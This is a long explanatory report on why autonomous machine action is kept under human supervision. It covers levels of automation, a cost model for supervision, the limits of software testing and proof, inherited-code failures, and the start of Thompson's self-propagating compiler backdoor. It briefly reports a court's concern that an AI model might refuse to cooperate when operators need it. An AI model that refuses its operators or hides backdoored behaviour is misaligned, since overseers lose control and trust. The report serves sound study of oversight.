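# Why autonomous machine action is kept under human supervision

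## What it means for a machine to advise, to act with approval, and to act alone

Human supervision of machines is any arrangement in which a person must consent to a machine's action or can stop it in time. The subject began in engineering, with aircraft, factories and remote-controlled vehicles, and now includes software that moves money and writes other software. A society can let such machines act on their own or only advise people, who then decide. People who favour limiting machines to advice commonly give three reasons. First, nobody can vouch for complex software inherited from others, because it may contain defects that make it do something its makers did not intend. Second, malware on computer networks, meaning software that acts against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on, could take over a machine that has the power to act. Third, many people distrust machine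 judgement or believe there are some decisions machines should not make.

Before weighing any of these, one has to know what counts as a machine acting. A bank transfer makes a convenient case.

### From a warning on a screen to a cancelled payment

Suppose a customer orders a transfer of £10,000 to an account she has never paid before. She may be buying a car, or a criminal may have tricked her into sending the money. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, explained in November 2024 guidance that a payment firm, such as her bank, may delay a payment by up to four business days while it investigates if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

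The bank runs a program that gives every transfer a fraud score. The program may follow written rules, or it may be a trained model, whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data. The bank can let either kind of program affect transfers in four ways.

A program works as an *advisory system* when its output changes nothing until a person acts on it. For example, the program may show a warning on a clerk's screen, but the clerk decides whether to send the £10,000 payment.

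Under *action with approval*, the program prepares the whole step, including the cancellation and the message to the customer, and carries it out only after the clerk consents. Unlike a program that only advises, it has the technical means to cancel payments, and it needs only one button press from the clerk to do so.

Under *monitored action*, the program acts at once while a person watches and can stop it. It holds the transfer as soon as the score passes a threshold, and a clerk watching the list of holds can lift any of them.

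In *autonomous action*, no one can consent to what the machine does or stop it in time. For example, a program cancels a transfer meant to pay for a car at three in the morning, the seller finds another buyer, and a clerk reads about the cancellation in a log after the weekend.

The log does not make the last case monitored action, because the person who read it did so too late to change what the program had done. The arrangement therefore depends on how long the action can be reversed, as well as on staffing. A clerk has days to lift a hold, but a payment that the program releases to a fraudster may become unrecoverable within minutes.

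A single program can also sit in several arrangements at once. If clerks see only the transfers with high scores, the program advises on those and acts autonomously on all the others, since it lets them through and nobody looks. Lawmakers have drawn similar lines inside a single process. In a drafting note of 2025, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation, proposed that automated monitoring could justify only the initial suspension of a payment. Notification, additional information and an assessment would have to follow before any final decision. (The EU's wider payments package had reached compromise texts by April 2026, according to Nonnemann (2026), in *New EU payment rules could expand fraud monitoring*, with formal adoption then expected that summer.)

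### Levels of automation

Engineers had sorted machines in this way long before banks did. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control unmanned undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs alone on the sea floor. Engineers therefore had to decide how to divide the work between an operator and a computer, and the report became known for a scale of ten possible divisions. The table below shows the version of the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, as reprinted in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019). The right-hand column matches the scale to the four arrangements.

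| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None: the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Action with approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Monitored action |
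| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Monitored if the person can still stop the effect, otherwise autonomous |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Usually autonomous |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects this | Usually autonomous |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Autonomous |

The upper levels are distinguished by what the machine reports, while the four arrangements are distinguished by whether anyone can still intervene, so level 7 can fit two of them. A simpler scale matches the arrangements better. As Gawron recounts, Endsley and Kiris distinguished five modes in 1995: no automation, decision support, "consensual" AI (the system acts if the human concurs), "monitored" AI (the human can only veto), and full automation. The last four correspond closely to advice, approval, monitoring and autonomy.

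Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also made a more substantial change to the old scale. They observed that automation can apply separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The fraud program might collect payment records and compute scores with no human involvement, stop at level 4 for the decision, and leave the cancellation to the clerk. "Highly automated" would describe the first two functions of such a system but not the last two. The distinction also shows a weakness in advice, since even a clerk who decides freely relies on what the program collected and how it summarised it.

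Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels in these scales more seriously than expected. Some aircraft operators count only three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the flight management computer engaged for hours. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex plants, agreed with a fellow researcher that models of this kind may fail to describe how operators behave in real systems. That is a fair objection to using a level to predict behaviour. It applies less to the four arrangements, which record only who has the power to stop what, not how well people use that power.

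### Autonomy as a design choice

The most recent versions of the scale concern AI agents. In this report, an AI agent is a trained model connected to tools that let it carry out many steps towards a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition even among the leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as language models that direct their own processes and use of tools.

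Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user. They imagine one agent with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the user's role. An *operator* plans and does the research while the agent offers search terms, summaries and code completions. A *collaborator* shares a plan with the agent, works alongside it and can take over its work at any time. A *consultant* gives preferences and feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs consent for a consequential step. An *observer* has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

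Approval comes near the autonomous end of this list but near the advisory end of the ten levels, because Feng and colleagues count how much the user contributes to a whole task, while the older scale rates one action at a time. An approver can veto the steps that need consent but has no say in the hundreds of others. In the terms used above, such an agent acts with approval on a few steps, and its action on the rest is monitored or autonomous. When the user is an observer, the agent's action is monitored if someone watches the log closely enough to use the off-switch in time, and autonomous otherwise.

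Businesses use their own terms for similar distinctions. At a London industry panel in September 2026, reported by Mondaq, the McKinsey consultant Sagar Shah distinguished between a human "in command", who must approve every binding action, one "in the loop", who can redirect the agent as it works, and one "on the loop", who steps in only when something looks wrong. He expected that over the following six to twelve months most live uses would still have a person approving or taking part in consequential decisions, and that more of the repeatable work would move to supervision within two to three years.

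Feng and colleagues argue that developers decide whether humans lose control, though forecasts like that one can make the loss sound like a by-product of better machines. In their simplest example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without anyone checking it. A far more capable agent, with access to the web and many other tools, has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Likewise, the bank can let a crude rule that cancels every large payment to a new account run unattended, or buy a much better fraud model without changing the clerk's role.

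The same paper acknowledges that an agent's capability may influence its autonomy, and the paper's proposed test of autonomy shows how hard the two are to separate. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent reaches a required score. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because its designers made it wait for consent or because it is not good enough to finish, and the score alone does not show which. The paper also points out that an agent that needs one simple approval to earn money on its own poses much the same risk as an agent that needs none. So capability does not determine how much approval an agent must seek, and a formal approval requirement does not guarantee much control.

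### When supervision pays

If the arrangement is a choice, there should be a way to compare the options. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a criterion for deciding whether a human or a machine should detect failures. The criterion depends on how often each one misses failures or raises false alarms, how good or bad the results of right and wrong decisions would be, and the prior probability of a failure. A similar calculation can compare a machine working alone with the same machine under a supervisor.

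Let *p* be the probability that the machine errs on a given action, and *L* the loss when an error goes through. The supervisor reviews each action at a cost of *r* and stops a share *c* of the errors, called the catch rate. The supervisor also wrongly overrules a share *f* of the machine's correct outputs, at a cost of *m* each time.

Without supervision, the expected loss per action is *p·L*. With supervision, the errors that slip past cost *p·(1−c)·L*, every action costs *r* to review, and wrong overrulings add *(1−p)·f·m*, where the factor *(1−p)* appears because only a correct output can be wrongly overruled. Subtracting one total from the other shows that supervision pays when

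*p·c·L > r + (1−p)·f·m*

Some invented figures for a bank's corporate payments desk illustrate when supervision is worth its cost. The program errs once in 1,000 payments (*p* = 0.001), and each error costs £1,000,000. A clerk reviews every payment at a cost of £20 each. She wrongly overrules 1% of the correct outputs, which costs £1,000 each time. If she catches half of the errors, supervision saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = £500 per payment and costs 20 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 1,000, or about £30. Supervision would break even if she caught only 30 ÷ 1,000, or about 3%, of the errors.

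The margin is that wide because the stakes are high. If each error lost £20,000 and the other figures stayed the same, even a clerk who caught every mistake would save only £20 per payment and cost £30. So a bank may sensibly review large transfers and let small ones through without review.

The cost of a wrong overruling, *m*, depends on which decision the clerk overrules. If the clerk delays a legitimate payment, *m* is modest but real. The law firm TLT notes that British payment firms are liable for the charges and interest that a delay causes their customers, whether or not the payment eventually goes out. But if the program rightly holds a fraudulent payment and the clerk releases it, *m* may be the whole sum. If the average *m* rose to £100,000, supervision would cost about £1,019 per payment, more than the £1,000 that a clerk with a perfect catch rate could save. Feng and colleagues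 allow for such cases, suggesting that full autonomy may be justified where the material is too complex for the user to follow and intervention makes the result worse.

The choice of arrangement mostly changes *r* and *c*. Approval requires a review of every action. Monitoring lets one clerk watch many actions, which lowers the cost and probably the catch rate too. Experiments are needed to measure catch rates in practice, but the technologist Rob Price, on the panel that Mondaq reported, said bluntly that people tend to skip alerts and rubber-stamp outputs. The same formula applies to advice, with the person who decides in the supervisor's place, as long as the machine can be kept to advising. Some researchers dispute that it can.

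Each of the three reasons for supervision affects a different part of this calculation. If nobody can vouch for the software, its error rate *p* is unknown. In the worked example, with a catch rate of one half, supervision pays whenever the program errs more often than about once in 17,000 payments. A bank that knows only that the rate is between one in a hundred and one in a million cannot tell from the formula whether it needs the clerk. But it can see that wrongly doing without the clerk could lose far more money than employing one unnecessarily. At one error in a hundred, the bank would lose a saving of nearly £5,000 per payment by not having the clerk, whereas at one in a million, an unnecessary clerk would waste roughly £30 per payment.

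Malware undermines the idea of an error rate. The formula treats errors as accidents spread over many payments, so that a thousand payments contain one error on average. An intruder who controls the program can make all thousand wrong in the same hour, and can choose the largest payments and the hour when the fewest clerks are on duty. Under monitored action, a clerk who has time to inspect 20 of them before the money leaves can stop at most 2%. She still saves the bank many times her wages, but the bank loses the other 980 payments. The bank can use the inequality to decide whether a supervisor is better than no supervisor, but not whether the machine should have had the power to pay. Action with approval works better against malware, provided that the intruder cannot also bypass the approval step, because payments wait until someone has reviewed them.

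The formula can account for distrust of machine judgement through a higher estimate of *p*, but it cannot account for the objection in principle that some decisions are not a machine's to make. If *p* were zero, the machine would never err, so supervision would bring burdens but no benefit, and the formula would favour removing the person. Someone who holds the objection would keep the person there anyway, because the objection does not depend on expected loss.

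## What testing and proof can show about a large program

The first reason for supervision is that a machine may act alone only if its operators know that it fails rarely enough, and nobody can know this about a large program.

Operators have two main ways to learn how often a program fails. They can run it many times and count the failures, or they can try to prove mathematically, from its code, that certain failures never happen.

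### How long a test has to run

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of its trials, and one trial has no influence on the next. The program then gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1−*p*)ⁿ. A tester who has just seen such a clean run can ask how large *p* could be before the run would count as a fluke. If she sets (1−*p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms, she gets *n*·ln(1−*p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1−*p*) is very close to −*p*, so

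*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the program's true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, it would get through *n* trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. After such a run, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

The bank's payments desk can work within this bound. In the earlier example, the clerk was no longer worth her cost once the program erred less than about once in 17,000 payments. The bank could establish such a rate by checking about 50,000 representative payments and finding no errors.

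Critical systems on civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate this by testing, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines running side by side. The requirement is not needlessly strict, because even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

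*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, asked whether engineers could shorten the test by extrapolating. As programmers find and fix defects, the failure rate falls, and a "reliability growth model" extends the falling curve into the future. The paper applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But each remaining defect takes longer to appear than the one before. To reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, programmers would have to wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, for the last defect they needed to fix to appear.

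The same paper describes an exception for programs that receive few inputs. If a program receives only one input a day in service, and each trial takes a tenth of a second, a tester can reach the same standard in about 16 months. This exception does not apply to flight control software, which takes ten or more inputs a second. It could help with a machine that acts rarely, if the tester can also tell quickly whether each answer was right.

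Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in a form that is easier to remember. Take an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t₀* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours is then

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

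Most observers do know something more, such as how well the same team's earlier programs have worked, but this helps less than one might expect. If a method of writing software has produced an ultra-reliable program eight times out of eight, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for an observer with no other knowledge still gives a 10% chance of failure on the ninth, far more than one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who tests a program for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably last a million hours only if that person essentially believed it before the test.

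Very reliable programs can still exist. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from the record of many switches in service, after the public had come to depend on them. A later paper by Littlewood, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, still described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

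### Why a successful test says little about the next input

A bridge's behaviour changes smoothly with its load, so a single test covers a range of conditions. If the bridge holds 40 tonnes, it can probably carry 30. An engineer can also build it to carry 80 and treat the extra capacity as a safety margin.

Software lacks this smoothness. Suppose the bank's program stores each payment in pence, in a format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. It handles a payment of £21,474,836.47 correctly, but if the payment is one penny larger, the stored amount may become a large negative number. Tests at £20 million and £21 million would not reveal the problem, and the tester has no "heavier load" to apply that would expose it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that particular, non-obvious combinations of events cause software failures, whereas a mechanical part usually fails under too much of some identifiable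 stress.

Testing every possible input is impractical. A program that takes just two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years to test them all.

Engineers deal with unreliable hardware by installing several copies of a part and taking a majority vote of their outputs. For software, separate teams write the same program, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with one run every second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the majority vote is wrong in a given hour is about one in 100 million. If they do not, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

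In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, so two typical versions failing independently would have failed together about once in two million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's version fail is likely to make another's fail. In experiments of this kind, voting among versions still improved on a single version, but by much less than it would have if failures were independent.

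Failures must be frequent enough to observe before an experiment can refute the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a tester would probably not see a joint failure in a century of watching.

### What a proof can establish

A proof avoids the sampling problem because it covers every input at once. It has other limits, and people sometimes overstate one of them, Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

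No checker can always tell whether a program will ever send a payment of more than £1 million. Suppose one could. Take any program that sends no payments, and write a new one that runs the old one to its end and then sends £2 million. The new program breaks the limit if and only if the old one finishes. The checker could therefore be used to find out whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

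The theorem rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Anyone can show, for example, that a short program will never exceed a payment limit if it checks every payment against the limit before sending it. A bank can also refuse to run any program that comes without a proof. Johnson and Butler concluded in *Design for Validation* that formal verification, meaning a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it.

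In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. The best-known counterexample is *seL4* (2009), in which Klein and colleagues verified the kernel of an operating system, the part that controls memory and decides which programs may use which resources. They proved that the kernel's code, about 8,700 lines of C, behaves only in ways its specification allows, and in doing so they found well over a hundred defects that earlier testing had missed.

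The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. At the same rate per line of kernel code, a proof for a program of ten million lines would take more than 20,000 person-years. The original proof also assumed that the hardware, about 600 lines of low-level code, and the compiler were correct. The compiler translates C into machine instructions and can itself contain defects or a backdoor.

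Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the C program prescribes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with different compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers. The few they found in CompCert were outside the proved parts. About six years of computing time revealed no wrong translation in the proved parts. This is good evidence that a proof can make a real difference to reliability, especially since the testers were trying to break the program.

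Errors can remain in the parts of a system that a proof does not cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy found 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate data across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the proved part to the network, the disk or the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Littlewood and Strigini had expected problems like these, because a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real world.

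De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, and used the theorem elsewhere. Nobody would do this for proofs about programs, they said, because those proofs are long and dull. Proof checkers have since overcome part of this objection, because a fairly small program can check every line of a 200,000-line proof. A checker can confirm that the code matches its specification, but only people can judge whether the specification describes what they want.

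Language models are changing how much work it takes to prove programs correct. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues assembled more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked existing models to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools do much of the proving automatically, but on only 27% in Lean, where the model must usually supply more of the steps itself. On a narrower set of Dafny tasks, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, and newer models probably do better. Most of these programs are tiny compared with a kernel, but the results matter because a checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so nobody has to trust the model.

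Specifications are hard to delegate to models. Ye and colleagues, in *VERINA* (2025), asked models to write them from English descriptions, and the best model got only about half of them right. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so if the specification is wrong, the proof can guarantee the wrong behavior.

For some tasks, nobody can write a specification. Banks use trained models to detect fraud because no formula separates fraudulent payments from honest ones. But a bank can specify the code around the model. It could prove, for example, that no payment above £10,000 leaves without a clerk's consent, whatever score the model gives. Engineers can prove such a property of a small piece of guard code much more easily than of the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts.

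The claim that nobody can know a large program's failure rate holds only where the acceptable rate is extremely low and nobody can specify what the program must do, or afford to prove that it does it. Weapons come close to meeting both conditions.

### Missile defence in 1985 and autonomous weapons in 2026

In the 1980s the United States planned the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet ballistic missiles. Its computers would have had to track thousands of objects and direct weapons at them within minutes. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had helped develop flight software for Navy aircraft, sat on a panel that advised the project on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

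His case combined the lack of smoothness in software with the circumstances of a nuclear attack. He argued that large programs become dependable only after people have used them under real conditions and corrected what went wrong. Nobody could test this one realistically before the war it was meant for. Its designers could not know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and the battle would be over too soon for anyone to repair the program or even intervene much. The blog Wordyard (2007) recounts that he disclaimed any political judgement and treated the matter purely as engineering.

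McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, soon replied in a July letter that the scientists who said the programs could not be made reliable were speaking beyond their competence to support a political cause. The charge about motive fits Parnas poorly, since he did not object to weapons work in general. The charge about competence is stronger if the scientists were claiming that the software *would* fail, because no result in computer science predicts that. But Parnas's essays were about whether the software could be trusted, and a program may work the first time even if its owners had no good reason to rely on it.

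In December 1985, the Eastport Study Group, which advised the project and had members from industry, government and universities, recommended developing the battle management software and the overall architecture together, so that designers would not settle on a plan that no programmer could carry out. Cohen and Seitz, in *Star Wars Software*, later defended the group's report and complained that Parnas was responding to his own concerns instead of to what the report said. A better architecture can make parts easier to test, but it does not provide a realistic test of the whole system. If every satellite runs the same program, they all share its defects.

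Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sided largely with the sceptics in 1988, finding a significant probability that software problems would cause the missile defence system to fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed this. The United States never built the full system, so events did not settle the question.

In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic made a related argument about its own models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions from its contracts, one for mass domestic surveillance and one for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human in the loop. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply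 not reliable enough" for such weapons. He did not call the weapons wrong in principle, as some states do in international talks. He thought they might even prove critical to national defence one day, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

Amodei's claim is weaker than Parnas's in one way, because it concerns the present and leaves open that research could change the answer. It also has less support. The statement gives no failure rate and no threshold at which the company would agree. The testing argument alone suggests that this threshold would be hard to state, since nobody can test a weapon in every situation it may face in war.

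The Pentagon's spokesman said that the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", but also that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he 'cannot in good conscience' bow to Pentagon's demands*). The dispute was therefore largely about who sets the limit on the use of such weapons.

Anthropic went to court after the government declared it a supply chain risk in March, which restricts the use of its products in defence contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic defeated one version of the designation in a California court in August. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another version, under a different statute, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion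 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court found it reasonable to fear that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, a concern about reliability that supported the government's case. A model can therefore be unreliable by attacking when it should not or by refusing when its operators need it, and a test would have to measure both.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, based on its record in similar cases.

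### Whether people meet the same standard

The other premise, that a machine needs a known and sufficiently low failure rate before it acts alone, sets a standard that nobody applies to people. Employers train and examine pilots and bank clerks, watch them for a while, and then rely on them without proof that they will always act correctly, accepting that they will make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini themselves remark that human surgery is quite failure-prone, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients.

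Testing is practical when a program only has to make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces. Suppose a clerk makes one mistake in every 1,000 payments. If the program processed about 3,000 payments without a mistake, that would show with 95% confidence that its error rate is lower than the clerk's.

Regulators do not always require proof that software is reliable before they allow its use. The guidance for airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method gives trustworthy figures. It calls for good engineering practice and documentation instead, and airliners fly with software developed this way. British nuclear guidelines were more cautious. Assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, and the plant had to get the rest of its safety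 from separate mechanisms.

The comparison with people is fair for average error rates, but averages don't show how errors are distributed. A clerk's mistake usually affects only her own work. A bank that runs one program on every desk has the same defect on all of them, and Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that buying from several suppliers would help less than the bank might hope. People's competence also tends to carry over from one case to the next, so a clerk who can handle a payment of £21 million can handle one that is a penny larger.

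The premise is also a problem for the people who rely on it, because a supervised machine can cause the same disasters as an unsupervised one. Suppose a program has run for 3,000 hours, about four months, without a failure. Its operators can then be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours. If the activity requires less than one failure in a billion hours, a supervisor would have to miss no more than one error in a million to meet that requirement, and no employer could demonstrate that anyone is that reliable. A supervisor who caught 90% of the errors would shorten the necessary test only from 340,000 years to 34,000.

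## Defects inherited from old code and from training data

Testing and proof work best when someone knows what a program is for and where it will run. Operators of large systems often lack this knowledge, because other people wrote most of their software long ago. Inheriting software here means relying on a program whose authors, assumptions or tools nobody can question any longer. For example, a bank's payments program might contain a rounding routine from 1989 that treats one type of account differently. Its author retired without explaining why, and the bank keeps the routine because the payments come out right. A bank that buys a trained model also inherits the model's training data, which nobody has read in full.

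### Programmers as archaeologists

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, imagined an extreme case of inherited code in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), in which interstellar traders' ships run on layers of software thousands of years old. *Software archeology in a mature programming environment* (akkartik.name, 2014) reproduces a passage in which the young Pham Nuwen examines the traders' clock. The clock seems to count seconds from the first moon landing, but at the very bottom is a small program that starts counting about fifteen million seconds later, at the zero of an early operating system. (Unix, which is still in use, counts from 1 January 1970.) In the novel, programmers designed some of the layers for very different situations, and the inconsistencies occasionally kill people.

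Pham proposes to rewrite everything. A colleague replies that this would take him and a thousand friends about a century, and that their version would have its own inconsistencies. So the traders employ specialists who search old code for something they can use. One of them has to cool the ship's sleeping crew without the usual fluid, so she adapts a package written for almost the same problem after a war five hundred years earlier. Alex Groce, a software engineering researcher who reviewed the novel, writes that trapdoors and undocumented features in an ancient sensor network drive much of the plot.

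In Vinge's novel, nobody understands the whole system, rewriting it would fail, and functions hidden in it long ago still work. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and a novel is not evidence for any of them. Groce notes that artificial intelligence is impossible in Vinge's universe, which rules out the obvious remedy of using it to read the code.

Rosenberg's 1980 MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, describes how real systems become incomprehensible without anyone intending it. So many people work on a large system over so many years that, in the end, no small group understands it. Employers reward a system that runs, and once it runs, many of its programmers move to other projects and leave maintenance to people who made none of the original decisions. Rosenberg quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who expected several programmers to test a program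 on their own examples and insert changes independently. Each change works in the cases its author tried, but nobody knows how the changes interact, so removing anything is risky and the system can only grow.

A large program can still be comprehensible. Rosenberg's examples are MACSYMA, which does algebra, and DENDRAL, which applies a theory of mass spectrometry. People could understand both because each follows a well-established theory. A bank's payments system is harder to understand because it follows decades of regulations, mergers and special requests.

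Rosenberg also observed that a program's comprehensibility depends on who is trying to understand it. An airline's reservation system can be clear to the clerks who use it and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Like the clerks, human supervisors usually know what the screen means but cannot trace how the program produced it, so they must either redo the work or accept the output, as British courts did for years with the Post Office's Horizon accounts.

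### A rocket and a stockbroker

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software reused from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4. The software ran in the unit that measures the rocket's position and motion, and one of its functions aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this had allowed controllers to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

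The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, whose largest value is 32,767. The original programmers had identified seven numbers that might overflow when converted. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, because those three would stay small on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, one of the unprotected numbers overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engines to correct a deviation that had never happened. Aerodynamic forces tore apart the rocket, which was carrying four scientific satellites. Common estimates put the loss at about $370 million.

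The code had been correct for Ariane 4. The source code did not explain why three numbers were left unprotected, so a programmer who read it years later had no warning that this choice depended on Ariane 4's flight path. The inquiry found that a simulation with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the fault, but the project had decided not to run one on the actual unit. The case therefore does not show that the software was beyond anyone's understanding.

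Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost even more in 2012 through Power Peg, a function it had retired in 2003 but never deleted from its order router. For each customer order, the router sent smaller orders to the exchanges until the full order was filled. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. For a new feature in July 2012, they reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician then missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new software.

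On 1 August, the switch started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, Power Peg kept sending orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight made about four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million.

People at Knight could have stopped the router at any time. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. When the losses began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Inherited defects make the error rate *p* in the supervision formula uncertain, and they also lower the catch rate *c*, because supervisors can hardly diagnose a function that they don't know exists.

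The SEC also faulted Knight for lacking an automatic limit that would have stopped orders once they exceeded what the firm could afford. A programmer could write such a limit without knowing anything about Power Peg, just as a bank can put guard code around a fraud model whose behavior nobody can fully specify. But the owner must be able to trust the guard code, and programmers build it with inherited tools that may have defects of their own.

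### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem with tools in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into software and triggers with a chosen input.

1. The compiler, which turns the source code that programmers write into machine code, is a program too. Its authors often write it in the language it translates, so an older copy of the compiler has to translate each new version.
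2. Suppose someone changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the program that checks logins. The source code of the login program remains clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the change.
3. The attacker therefore makes a second change. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
4. The attacker translates this version once and then deletes both changes from the source code. All the source code is now clean. The machine code of the compiler still contains both changes, and passes them on to every new compiler that anyone builds with it.

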